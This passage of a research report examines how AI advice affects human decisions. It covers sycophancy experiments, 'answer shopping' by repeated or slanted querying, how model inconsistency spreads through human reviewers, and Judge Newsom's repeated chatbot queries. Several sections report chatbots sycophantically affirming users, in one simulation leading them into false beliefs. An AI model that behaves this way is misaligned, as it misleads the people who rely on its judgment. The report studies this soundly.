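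People who got approval felt more in the right, by about 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0 points on a seven-point scale in the three experiments. They were also less willing to apologise or repair the relationship in other ways. They rated the approving replies as better, and those who had chatted about a real conflict were 13% more inclined to return to the approving AI. Trust in the AI itself, reported for two of the experiments, was 6% to 9% higher with approval. Telling people that a reply came from an AI instead of a person lowered their trust in it but did not weaken its effect on their judgment.

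These differences are all between approval and disapproval, because the experiments had no neutral adviser and no group without advice. Criticism may have lowered people's certainty as much as praise raised it.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) included decisions made without AI advice and reached a more reassuring result. They gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how much to invest or how much money to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then chatted with an AI based on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 before making some of the decisions, and made the others without a chat.

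The ordinary version of the AI was sycophantic, in that 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. Even so, it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together than no chat did. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted the opposite. Instructing the AI to be more sycophantic shrank this moderating effect until it was no longer detectable. The ordinary AI probably had a moderating effect because, despite its sycophancy, it still told people things they had not considered. The ordinary AI also made people more accurate on questions with right answers and more confident in their final choices.

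The two studies are compatible. People may defend their own conduct in a quarrel more strongly than they defend a decision about a few dollars, and an ordinary chatbot that mixes support with information differs from one that simply approves. A caseworker's decision about a stranger's housing application doesn't closely resemble either situation.

The studies also differ on whether people like sycophancy. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment found the more sycophantic AI less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) helps explain this because it compares an ordinary model with both more and less sycophantic versions. In the study, 200 people discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with GPT-5.4-mini, and 198 others used it for feedback on emails. Each participant used the ordinary model, one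 of two sycophantic versions, or an "objective" version instructed to put accuracy before agreement.

In tests where a simulated user kept pushing for a different answer, the objective version was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary model and 8.7% for the most sycophantic version. But people rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than all the others, and less trustworthy than the ordinary model. The sycophantic versions were rated no better than the ordinary one. People therefore seem to dislike a drop from the usual level of agreement more than they like an increase.

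In the policy discussions, people changed their opinions about equally often whichever version they talked to, but those who talked to the objective one were more likely to become less confident. An office that chose its model by staff satisfaction might reject the one that best withstood pressure from staff.

People easily spot heavy flattery. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), they rated highly sycophantic chatbots as far more sycophantic than restrained ones (effect size 2.32). Flattery at the level common in commercial systems may be harder to notice. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues often described the approving AI as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

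Some users lose faith in an AI's advice once they notice that it tends to agree with them. In the user discussions analysed in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), people complained that ChatGPT's feedback meant nothing if it would validate any position, and some began to doubt work it had praised. Other users valued the support ChatGPT gave them.

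Suspecting a chatbot of sycophancy may protect users only partially. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulated perfectly rational users, some of whom knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic. The informed users spiralled into false beliefs less often than the others, but generally still more often than with a chatbot whose errors were unrelated to their views.

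A caseworker can also avoid telling the model which answer they favor. In the experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann, the standard opening messages stated the participant's leaning, and the AI's first reply was 23 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported that leaning. If the caseworker privately records a first answer and then asks a neutral question, the model is less likely to simply repeat their view, so its agreement is better evidence that the answer is right.

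## Do people keep asking until the AI gives the answer they want?

A caseworker who asks a neutral question can still bias the result by asking it again each time the model answers "reject" and stopping at the first "approve". This answer shopping can happen whenever the model's answers vary and the caseworker prefers one of them, even if the caseworker never argues with the model.

### When does asking again become shopping?

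Caseworkers often have good reasons to ask the AI again. The first question may have been vague, a payslip may have been missing, or the answer may contain an obvious mistake. They may also want to see how stable the answer is. Repeated asking is answer shopping if the decision to stop depends on which answer came up. One way to check is to picture the same session with every "approve" and "reject" swapped. A caseworker who always asks five times would stop at the same point, as would one who stops when either answer has a clear lead, but one who keeps asking until the AI gives the answer they want would stop at a different point.

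A caseworker with a good reason to ask the model again is still shopping for an answer if they apply that reason to only one kind of recommendation. If they check the model's reasoning only when it recommends rejection, they will find some real mistakes and feel justified each time they ask again, while approvals with equally bad reasoning will go through unchecked.

Shopping can work quickly. If the wanted answer appears in 20% of draws, the probability of getting it at least once in five independent tries is

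1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67

and in ten tries it is 0.89.

An answer's value as evidence depends on how much more often the model gives it when it is right than when it is wrong. Suppose the model answers "approve" 90% of the time on files that deserve approval and 20% of the time on files that don't. A single "approve" then favors approval by 0.9 / 0.2, or 4.5 to 1. If someone asks five times, the model will answer "approve" at least once on almost every deserving file, but also on 67% of undeserving ones, so getting at least one "approve" favors approval by only about 1.5 to 1.

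The last column of the table assumes that half of all files deserve approval.

| What the caseworker does | "Approve" on deserving files | "Approve" on undeserving files | Odds in favor of approval | Approved files that deserve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks once | 90% | 20% | 4.5 to 1 | 82% |
| Asks once more, but only after a "reject" | 99% | 36% | 2.8 to 1 | 73% |
| Asks up to five times, stopping at "approve" | 100% | 67% | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
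| Asks five times and takes the majority | 99% | 6% | 17 to 1 | 94% |

When a caseworker asks the AI a second time only after an unwelcome answer, wrongful approvals nearly double. Asking five times gives strong evidence if the caseworker counts every answer, but keeping only the one they like makes that evidence weak.

The damage comes from discarding the earlier answers. A "reject" followed by an "approve" occurs on 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% of deserving files and 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of undeserving ones, so the pair favors rejection by 1.8 to 1. Two rejections followed by an approval favor rejection by 14 to 1. A supervisor who saw every answer could weigh them correctly, regardless of why the caseworker stopped asking, but one who saw only the final approval would take it as good evidence for approving the file.

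All of this assumes that the model's answers to a given file vary independently. A model could instead always approve the same fifth of the undeserving files and always reject the rest. It would be just as accurate when asked once, but asking it five times would still produce an "approve" on only 20% of undeserving files. Real models fall between these extremes, and recent ones are closer to the second because they seldom change a verdict when someone repeats the question. In *Jagged Judges*, sustained challenges reversed far more verdicts than repetition did, so someone seeking a particular answer from these models would usually get further by arguing.

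### Has anyone observed people doing this?

There appears to be no published experiment or usage log showing what people with a stake in an AI's answer do when they can regenerate the answer, rephrase the question or push back. Several studies come close, but each lacks something essential.

In one of the two experiments in *Confirmation bias*, 192 people discussed four difficult questions with GPT-3.5, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Buttons let them ask the model the original question, regenerate its reply and reset the conversation, so they could have kept asking until they got an answer they wanted. But they had no reason to want one answer more than the other. Half of them knew about a possible £6 bonus, which depended on whether their questioning methods would help an AI answer similar questions more accurately.

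Participants in the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues had a stake in the decision because they could keep any lottery money they did not give away. They also recorded a preference before they chatted, which would make it easier to detect whether they kept asking until the AI agreed with them. However, the AI usually affirmed what they were already inclined to do, so few people needed to ask again. In the study by Conlon and Schwardmann, conversations had to last between two and a half and four minutes, and the researchers paid participants extra for staying engaged and on topic. The time at which a participant stopped is therefore weak evidence of whether they had heard what they wanted.

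Some study designs prevent people from shopping for the answer they want. In the second study of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), 310 people answered six questions, and those in the AI group could consult an AI on each one. The researchers used fixed responses to avoid failures and delays, so asking again could not produce a different answer. The think-aloud study by Kim and colleagues let people ask again, but it used factual and mathematical questions, where they had no reason to want a particular answer.

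Usage logs, by contrast, show people asking freely but don't show what answer they wanted. WildChat is a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from people who got free access in return for sharing their transcripts. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) uses a release covering April 2023 to July 2025 and notes that users gave no ratings, so the logs can show only whether someone continued after a reply. A user who took the same question to a different chatbot would appear to have stopped asking.

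Many repeated requests in such logs are probably innocent. *WildChat* (2024), the paper that introduced the collection, notes that prompts are often not explicit enough for the model to meet users' needs in one exchange. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) describes two users who repeated a request without saying what was wrong with the first reply. One wanted prompts for designing phone wallpaper and added the word "Best" the second time. The other asked for 20 more summer-camp themes, then another 20. Neither request had a right answer that the user might have been trying to avoid.

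Users' complaints change the AI's next answer, but not always for the better. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) analyzed WildChat conversations using an automated scorer. The scorer rated the reply that followed a user's negative feedback higher than the original reply 74% of the time when it took the feedback into account, but only 29% of the time when it did not. The second reply tended to suit the complaint better and the original question worse. This would help if the user had clarified what they meant, but hurt if they had merely objected to a correct answer.

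Researchers could test for answer shopping directly by randomly assigning participants to gain from either "approve" or "reject", then letting them ask the AI as often as they liked. If those who gained from "approve" were more likely to stop asking after receiving it than those who gained from "reject", the difference would measure shopping. Without such a test, the evidence is indirect and comes from research on how people phrase questions, recheck bad news and choose advisers, and on what a determined shopper could achieve.

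### Questions that favor one answer

People can bias an answer before they see it by how they word the query. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 participants on "directionally narrow" searches, such as "caffeine health risks", which presuppose part of the answer.

In one study, 768 people stated their beliefs about six topics, including caffeine, crime rates and nuclear energy, and wrote a search term for each. Between 9% and 34% of the terms were narrow, depending on the topic. People's terms tended to match their beliefs, but only weakly, with correlations of 0.13 to 0.24. The correlation was 0.34 when another 713 people each chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about.

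The wording of the query affected what people believed afterwards. The researchers randomly assigned 774 people to read ChatGPT's reply to one of two opposing queries, such as "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad". For nuclear energy, gas prices and crime rates, the two groups' beliefs then differed by about half a standard deviation. ChatGPT's replies acknowledged the other side. But Urminsky says in an interview for Chicago Booth Review's *Should AI Disagree with You?* (2026) that the results suggest a short caveat at the end is not enough.

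The wording of a search can also affect what people do. Among 346 students who searched Google for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine, 52% of those who looked up benefits chose a caffeinated energy drink to take home, compared with 36% of those who looked up risks.

In a study of 130 people, there was no sign that a second search made people more open to changing their minds. Half of them did a second search on caffeine in their own words. Their final beliefs correlated with their original ones at 0.73, compared with 0.58 among people who had searched once, though this difference could be due to chance.

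This is weaker evidence of shopping than it might seem. Only 8% of participants in the food study, and 7% in a later study with a chatbot, said they were trying to confirm their beliefs. People may not recognise or admit such a motive, but the effect persisted when the researchers excluded those who admitted it. Narrow wording explained only a small part of why beliefs persisted. In a further study with 751 people, those whose beliefs differed by one point before the search differed afterwards by an average of 0.64 points when they used their own search terms, and 0.55 points when everyone used a balanced one. Urminsky says that people's goals would be quite different on hot-button political issues.

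A caseworker who wants the truth could therefore still ask "Does the applicant's illness justify approval?" and get a more favorable answer than a neutral question would have produced. Suppose this wording raises the rate of "approve" from 20% to 40% on undeserving files and from 90% to 95% on deserving ones. Even if the caseworker asked only once, "approve" would then be only 2.4 times as likely on a deserving file as on an undeserving one, instead of 4.5 times. If the caseworker kept asking with this wording until the AI said "approve", up to five times, the ratio would fall to 1.1, making the approval almost useless as evidence.

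Changing the chatbot's replies worked better than warning users. When Leung and Urminsky prompted people to consider how the opposite search term might have affected their beliefs, the gap in beliefs between those who looked up benefits and those who looked up risks shrank by about half, from 1.67 to 0.87 points on a seven-point scale. In the chatbot study, 793 people wrote their own questions about age and mental ability. Those who received balanced replies ended up with more positive beliefs than those who received narrowly relevant ones (3.98 against 3.40), and they found the replies just as useful. Urminsky also describes an early AI version of Microsoft's search engine Bing that sometimes rewrote slanted queries as balanced ones. The effect of slanted queries on beliefs disappeared on the topics where Bing did this.

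### Checking bad news more than good

Psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez studied something closer to a biased decision about when to stop. In an experiment published in 1992, they told participants they were testing for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Participants put saliva on a strip of paper and waited to see whether it turned green. Some believed green meant they had the deficiency, and others that it meant they did not. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed color. According to Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*, people who hoped to see green waited much longer before accepting the result than people who hoped not to.

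Waiting could not change the strip's result. But a chatbot occasionally gives a different answer by chance, so anyone who asks enough times will get the one they want. The caseworker also has less at stake than someone who fears for their health.

A second experiment by Ditto and Lopez is closer to a caseworker's position. Participants judged a student's intelligence by turning over cards with information about the student, most of it unflattering, and could stop once they reached a firm conclusion. Participants who disliked the student stopped after a few cards, while those who liked the student kept going, apparently looking for something favorable. A caseworker who feels sympathy for an applicant might treat a model's answers the same way, although each card held new information and asking the model again does not provide any.

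Kunda's *The case for motivated reasoning* (1990) distinguishes the goal of being accurate from the goal of reaching a particular conclusion. People who want to be accurate put more effort into the question and process the information more deeply. People who want a particular conclusion use the beliefs and strategies most likely to lead to it, but only as far as they can construct a justification that seems reasonable.

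Language models may make it easier for people to justify the conclusion they want. A caseworker who wants to approve a doubtful application normally has to think of a respectable argument for it. If the model answers "approve" on the third try, it supplies that argument. The legal expert who compared contradictory AI answers found no unsound analysis on either side, so an argument obtained by asking again could satisfy both the caseworker and anyone who later reads the file. No experiment has tested whether people reach more self-serving conclusions when a model writes the justification.

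### Choosing whom to ask

A caseworker could take the question to whichever model or colleague is most likely to agree, instead of asking the same model again. In Jaquiery and Yeung's experiments, people who got no feedback favored advisers who agreed with them, though most people who got feedback preferred accuracy. In one version of the dot-judging task, participants got to know two advisers over 30 trials each, then chose between them on further trials. One adviser was right 80% of the time and agreed with the participant on 63% of trials. The other was right 60% of the time and agreed on 54%. *Psychology of advisor choice* explains the setup in more detail.

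Favoring agreement was partly sensible there, because the adviser who agreed more often was also more accurate. Participants also chose an adviser before hearing the advice, so they could not dislike one adviser's answer and go to the other, as an answer shopper would. The same work reviews older research on how people choose news and other sources. The evidence that people seek out sources likely to agree with them is moderate, while the evidence that they avoid sources likely to disagree is poor, and it becomes less persuasive as the tasks become more realistic.

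*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of AI advice, found that people reading advice on dilemmas favored an adviser that argued from their own values but recommended a different decision from the one those values seemed to support. The researchers suggest that people seek advice partly to consider alternatives. This counts against the idea that people simply want their own opinion repeated, although reading advice on a dilemma is different from needing a particular answer to close a file.

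People can also favor the answer they want without asking again, by following advice only when it suits them. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested a form of this, which they call selective adherence, in the Netherlands. Their 904 participants were more likely to follow a prediction about a person when it matched a stereotype about that person's group. It made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert. The pattern did not appear when the researchers repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants. They suggest that a recent scandal over the Dutch authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefits had made civil servants more alert to the problem.

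That experiment measured the influence of stereotypes, which a caseworker may hold without wanting any particular outcome. It also gave people one prediction at a time. If people do accept advice more readily when it is welcome, an inconsistent model gives them more such advice to accept.

The best evidence that people with something at stake shop for opinions comes from auditing. A company that expects an unfavorable report on its accounts can replace its auditor. Comparing reports before and after a switch can't show whether this works, because companies that switch are often in trouble and might have received an even worse report if they had stayed. *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?* (Lennox, 2000) instead uses a statistical model to predict what report each British company in the study would have received if it had made the opposite decision about switching. The companies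 would have received unfavorable reports more often under the opposite decision, which suggests that they were successfully shopping for better reports.

The conclusion depends on how well the model predicts audit reports that were never written. The incentives also differ, because an auditor may lose fees by displeasing a client, a risk that a language model doesn't face. A caseworker has less to gain than a company does from shopping for a favorable answer, but asking a chatbot again takes seconds, while changing auditors is slow, expensive and visible to outsiders.

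### How far could a determined shopper get?

Researchers increasingly use language models to label texts, for example to mark each sentence in a party manifesto as economically left-wing or right-wing. They then use the labels to test hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones. A researcher who doesn't like the result can try another model or reword the instructions.

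Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, calculated how often this would work. They tested 2,361 hypotheses using 13 million labels from 18 models on 37 labelling tasks, with five to seven versions of the instructions for each task. They compared the results with those based on human labels, using the conventional 5% threshold for statistical significance.

| What a researcher might want | How often at least one combination of model and instructions produced it |
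|---|---|
| A significant effect where the human labels showed none | 94.4% |
| No significant effect where the human labels showed one | 98.1% |
| A significant effect in the opposite direction | 68.3% |

The temperature was 0 throughout, so these results came from changing the model or the wording, not from random sampling. Restricting the choice to the seven best models lowered the first two figures to about 70% and 68%. A reader would be unlikely to notice, because each combination of model and wording looks reasonable on its own.

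These percentages are lower than they would be if each try were independent. Any one of the seven best models, with one set of instructions, produced a false effect about 27% of the time. At that rate, five independent tries would produce at least one false effect 80% of the time, and 35 would almost always do so. With seven models and at least five versions of the instructions, a researcher had 35 or more combinations to try, yet these produced a false effect for only 70% of hypotheses. Different models and wordings often led to the same conclusion, which limited what a shopper could find. Even so, shopping raised the rate of false effects from 27% to 70%.

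The risk of a wrong conclusion was highest for borderline results. It approached 70% when the human labels put a hypothesis close to the significance threshold, even without deliberate shopping for a preferred result. Similarly, a caseworker would find it easiest to get a different answer on files that could reasonably go either way, and personal sympathy may also have the most influence on those files.

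The study shows what researchers could achieve by shopping, but doesn't measure how many do it. Its models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may leave less room for it. Each hypothesis also depended on hundreds or thousands of labels, so small changes in many labels could add up to a different conclusion, whereas a caseworker has to change a single verdict.

### People who stop after one answer

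Many people never ask for another opinion, even when it takes a single click. In *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024), people decided whether 20 movie reviews were positive or negative, with an AI's verdict beside each review. In the third experiment, some of the 336 participants could press a button to see what another person had thought. Only 34% in one group and 39% in another ever did.

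People who did ask for second opinions seemed to have a slight sense of when they needed help. In the group whose second opinions usually agreed with the AI, people asked for one on 51% of the reviews the AI had misjudged and 47% of those it had judged correctly. In the group whose second opinions agreed less often, the rates were 43% and 37%. Across both groups, the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance.

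Lu and colleagues then compared people who had asked for a second opinion at least once with people who could not, matched on characteristics such as age and education. When second opinions usually agreed with the AI, those who asked followed its wrong verdicts less often (47% against 61%) and did not reject significantly more of its correct ones. When second opinions agreed less often, those who asked followed fewer wrong verdicts but rejected more correct ones. Accuracy did not improve significantly in either case. The comparisons included only 31 and 44 people who had asked, and the matching cannot rule out other differences between the groups.

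In the first two experiments, second opinions appeared automatically, which reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance. Letting people choose when to ask may therefore be better than showing them every opinion, at least when they have no reason to prefer one answer. Nobody in these experiments cared whether a review was positive, so the low rate of asking may not apply to a caseworker who has just received an unwelcome recommendation.

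Even a few caseworkers who keep asking until they get an "approve" could affect an office's decisions. In the earlier example, a caseworker who asks once gets an "approve" on 20% of undeserving files. If one caseworker in ten asks up to five times, stopping at the first "approve", and the others ask once, the office-wide rate rises to about 25%.

### Errors that come to light on a second try

Asking again can also reveal that the first answer was wrong. In the GPT-3.5 experiment from *Confirmation bias*, each participant faced one question that the model had answered wrong when the researchers asked it directly. Participants got 72 of these 192 questions right. In 20 of those 72 conversations, the model simply supported the right answer, either because of how the participant phrased the question or by chance. In another 40, participants drew out contradictions, pieced together the right answer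 by probing the model in different ways, or both.

These participants took the contradictions as a reason to doubt the model. Someone looking for a particular answer might ask many of the same questions, but would then choose the response they wanted. The instructions had encouraged cross-examination by suggesting, for example, that participants ask about each possible answer separately and reset the conversation in between. People without that guidance might probe less carefully.

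Participants who questioned the model were also no more accurate than if they had simply accepted its first answer. Their accuracy rose from 55% before the conversations to 71% afterwards, but the model alone was right on 75% of the questions. They corrected 72 of the model's mistakes, but their final answers were wrong on roughly 100 questions that it had answered correctly.

The same researchers reanalysed data from a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, in which people also questioned a language model. On factual questions, people who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly than those who had one or none. They may have asked more when they found a question difficult, so this doesn't show that the extra exchanges made their answers worse.

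## What does variable advice do to the quality of human oversight?

When a housing office has a caseworker sign every decision made with an AI model's advice, it expects the review to keep the model's right answers, catch its wrong ones and treat like cases alike. Oversight quality is how well the review does these three things. Consistency is the hardest to check, because an office rarely decides the same case twice.

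### How noise passes through a reviewer

Suppose a model recommends approving a particular application in 70% of draws. The caseworker would refuse it if working alone, but adopts the model's "approve" 80% of the time. If the model's answer is "reject", the caseworker refuses, as they would have done anyway. The chance of approval is then

0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56

If two applicants have identical files, the chance that the office approves one and refuses the other is

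2 × 0.56 × 0.44 = 0.49

The caseworker alone would have refused both, and the model alone would have treated them differently 42% of the time. The caseworker and the model together are less consistent than either would be alone.

| How often the caseworker adopts "approve" | Chance of approval | Chance that two identical cases get different decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 70% | 42% |
| 80% | 56% | 49% |
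| 50% | 35% | 46% |
| 20% | 14% | 24% |
| Never | 0% | 0% |

Partial reliance is so inconsistent because it adds the caseworker's own variation to the model's. If both applicants had received the same draw, the 49% rate of different decisions would fall to 22% on average, all of it from the caseworker. With a steadier model, the caseworker accounts for most of the inconsistency. If the model recommended approval in 98% of draws, identical cases would still get different decisions 34% of the time, and a perfectly steady model would lower that only to 32%.

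A consistent decision can still be wrong. The caseworker working alone would refuse the application every time, but with the noisy advice would approve it 56% of the time. The advice therefore makes the right decision more likely if the application deserves approval, and less likely if it deserves refusal.

Noisy advice can also make colleagues disagree less often. Suppose a second caseworker would approve the file if working alone, but adopts an opposing answer from the model 80% of the time. That caseworker approves the file 76% of the time. The model then reduces how often the two caseworkers disagree about this file from 100% to 47%.

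A caseworker who sees only one recommendation per file can't detect this variation. Over 100 files like the one in the example, the model would recommend about 70 approvals and 30 rejections. A perfectly consistent model would produce the same record if it judged 70 applicants deserving and 30 undeserving. Learning the right answers later wouldn't help much, because an error the model makes only some of the time looks the same as one it makes every time. A supervisor who audits the files has the same problem, because each file contains only one recommendation and the caseworker's decision.

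To measure the inconsistency, the office could put disguised copies of old files into caseworkers' queues and compare the decisions. It would need many copies, because if 5% of files were as borderline as the example and decisions on the rest never varied, 100 copied files would typically produce only two or three conflicts. Copying only borderline files would reveal the problem sooner. Rerunning the model on the same files would show how much of the inconsistency came from the model.

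### Does a reviewer improve on the AI alone?

Across many tasks, people do better with AI than without it, but usually not as well as the better of the two, person or AI, would do alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI outperformed people without it by 0.53 standard deviations (Hedges' g, 95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61), which would lift an average performer to about the 70th percentile of those working alone.

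For 171 of the results, the researchers could also compare people with AI to the AI alone. In those results, people with AI did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52). The same researchers' 2024 meta-analysis, which covered mostly older kinds of AI, found that people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23.

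The comparison with the better performer is demanding because the better performer is identified after the results are in, and some come out ahead partly by luck. The results also varied widely between studies. AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction for *AutoAnalysis*, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The pooled outcomes measure performance, such as accuracy or speed, so they don't show whether people with AI treat similar cases the same way.

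Whether human review helps depends largely on whether the person or the AI performs better alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports results from the 2024 meta-analysis. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. If models keep improving, more offices will be in the second situation, where a typical reviewer lowers accuracy by overriding correct answers. An office may still want a person to answer for each decision, but it can't assume that the person's approval makes the decision more accurate.

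Human-AI combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. This finding comes from an exploratory analysis of studies that differed in many other ways, so the division of labor may not be the cause. Still, it suggests an alternative to having caseworkers review everything. For example, the model could check the arithmetic on rent and income while the caseworker judges the applicant's circumstances.

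### Errors caught and right answers overturned

Averages like these combine the mistakes that reviewers correct with the ones they introduce. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) counted the two separately in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They asked 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw an answer from CORA, an AI system that searches and cites medical texts, and could change their own answer.

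The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. They adopted CORA's answer in 64.3% of the cases where only CORA was right, and kept their own in 64.6% of the cases where only they were initially right. The paper's counts imply that CORA was right on 87.5% of these decisions, so the physicians did worse than they would have by always accepting its answer.

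The physicians' reactions depended heavily on whether they thought CORA's sources supported its answer:

| Did the physician judge that a source supported CORA's answer? | Right advice adopted | Right first answers kept |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 76.9% | 34.8% |
| No | 34.0% | 92.0% |

Physicians had good reason to check the sources, because CORA was right on 92.9% of questions where most of the physicians who rated its sources found support for its answer, and on 65.8% of the others. Physicians still usually accepted wrong answers that looked well supported, but only 23 decisions fell into that group. A model that changes its answer between draws may also change its citations, and a reviewer who sees one draw would see only the sources cited for that answer.

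The balance was less favorable in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), where pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in tissue samples. In 560 assessments with AI support, they switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold 67 times, rightly in 29 cases and wrongly in 38. Time pressure didn't make harmful switches more common, but it seemed to make the resulting estimates less accurate. The ratio of good to bad switches depends on how often the AI is wrong, so it wouldn't apply to a more accurate system.

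*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues in which wrong advice had a much larger effect. The researchers gave 27 radiologists 40 cases, 12 with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. Wrong suggestions cut the rate of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

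Those figures give a rough idea of how much of a model's noise would reach the diagnosis, if we treat all mammograms as alike and all radiologists at the same level of experience as alike. If a model's suggestion for a mammogram is right in 70% of draws, an inexperienced radiologist would rate the mammogram correctly 62% of the time. If two inexperienced radiologists each saw a separate draw, one would be right and the other wrong 47% of the time, compared with 32% if the model were always right. Very experienced radiologists would let through less of the noise, but still a good deal of it, with corresponding figures of 41% and 29%.

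Radiologists can under-rely on AI too. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Agarwal and colleagues found in 2023 that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and wrongly treated them as independent of their own judgement.

Results from medicine may not transfer to a housing office, where the right answer is often less clear and staff are trained differently. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found in the Netherlands that reactions can also differ between groups in one country.

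### A judge who asked 30 times

In 2024, an American judge noticed that a chatbot had answered the same question in two different ways, and investigated. The judge, Kevin Newsom of the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, was hearing *United States v. Deleon*, an appeal over the sentence of a man who had pointed a gun at a cashier across a shop counter, taken the money and left within about a minute. Sentencing guidelines call for a harsher sentence if a robber "physically restrained" someone, and the court's precedents required it to count Deleon's actions as physical restraint. Newsom accepted this but thought the precedents were wrong, and wrote a separate opinion on what the phrase ordinarily means.

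Newsom asked ChatGPT, "What is the ordinary meaning of 'physically restrained'?" It gave a definition based on physical force or devices. Newsom was wary of accepting this answer because it matched what Newsom already thought, and went on to ask Claude the same question twice, getting slightly different answers. Newsom was surprised enough to ask GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash the question ten times each, in a new chat each time.

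The 30 answers differed in length, structure and examples, but all described restraint by bodily contact or a physical object. Newsom concluded that they shared a "common core" and that the small differences were no cause for concern.

This procedure was much better than asking once. The new chats kept earlier answers from influencing later ones. Newsom asked each model the same number of times and printed every answer in an appendix, so readers don't have to worry that unwelcome answers were left out.

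Ten matching answers from a model are good evidence that it usually defines the phrase this way. If a model gave a contrary definition in 26% of chats, ten chats would contain none only about 5% of the time. Rarer exceptions could easily have gone unseen, since a model that gave a contrary definition in 10% of chats would have a 35% chance of giving none in ten.

Repetition could not show that the definition was right, because all three models might repeat the same mistaken idea of how Americans use the phrase. Newsom also suggests that the small differences between answers are a virtue, because a survey of ordinary people would produce similar variety. But the variety in a model's answers depends partly on its temperature setting, which is unrelated to how people speak, so the spread of 30 chatbot answers doesn't measure how much 30 people would differ.

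The 30 answers also don't settle whether Deleon physically restrained the cashier. According to a footnote in the opinion, Newsom asked the models for a definition but did not ask them to apply it to the facts. Several of the definitions include confining someone to a space. The trial judge had found that the gun "restrained the victim to the space where he was standing", so someone could accept those definitions and still argue for the harsher sentence.

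Models may vary more when they have to apply a phrase. *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?* (Waldon, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes a test by Lee and Egbert, based on an earlier insurance case in which Newsom had also consulted chatbots. They asked ChatGPT 100 times whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". It answered yes 68 times, said "could be, but not in the traditional sense" 18 times, and made its answer depend on conditions 14 times. Two answers chosen at random would fall into different categories 49% of the time. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the models that Newsom used, which side should win an appeal. Both models sometimes changed their answer from one side to the other.

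Repeating one wording also doesn't show how the model would answer a different one. Waldon and colleagues asked a small open model what "kinds of meanings" people associate with "physically restrained", and its list included feeling held back emotionally or psychologically. They see this as contradicting the physical definition the model had given in response to Newsom's wording. The evidence is weak, because asking for several kinds of meaning invites a longer list, and they sampled only one answer for each wording. In their stronger trampoline example, adding "If not, what would you call it?" to the question changed the model's answer from a qualified yes to "not typically".

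Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of wording on a larger scale in *Prompting from the bench*. They asked 15 models about 138 invented insurance claims, wording each question in nine ways. One question was whether cover for car "accessories" includes a damaged GPS unit. All nine wordings produced the same verdict in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and claim. The researchers warn that this invites "prompt shopping", in which people reword a question until they get the answer they want.

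The headline figure exaggerates the problem for anyone using a good model. Most of the models were small, several had no training in following instructions, and one wording asked whether the model disagreed that someone was *not* covered, which would confuse many people. GPT-4 gave the same verdict for at least seven of the nine wordings on 125 of the 138 claims. But when Purushothama and colleagues compared the models with a survey of more than 1,300 Americans, GPT-4 matched the majority's verdict only 83% of the time, even with its best wording. A survey like this can test whether a model's reading matches ordinary usage, which repeated queries cannot do.

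When a poll asks Americans what a word means, the share who give each answer is a fact about how they use the language, even though their answers differ. Critics on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, object that if a chatbot answers the same question differently over time, its answers are opinion rather than empirical fact. By that standard, the poll would not be empirical either. However, the share of chatbot answers is harder to interpret because it changes with the temperature setting and the wording of the question.

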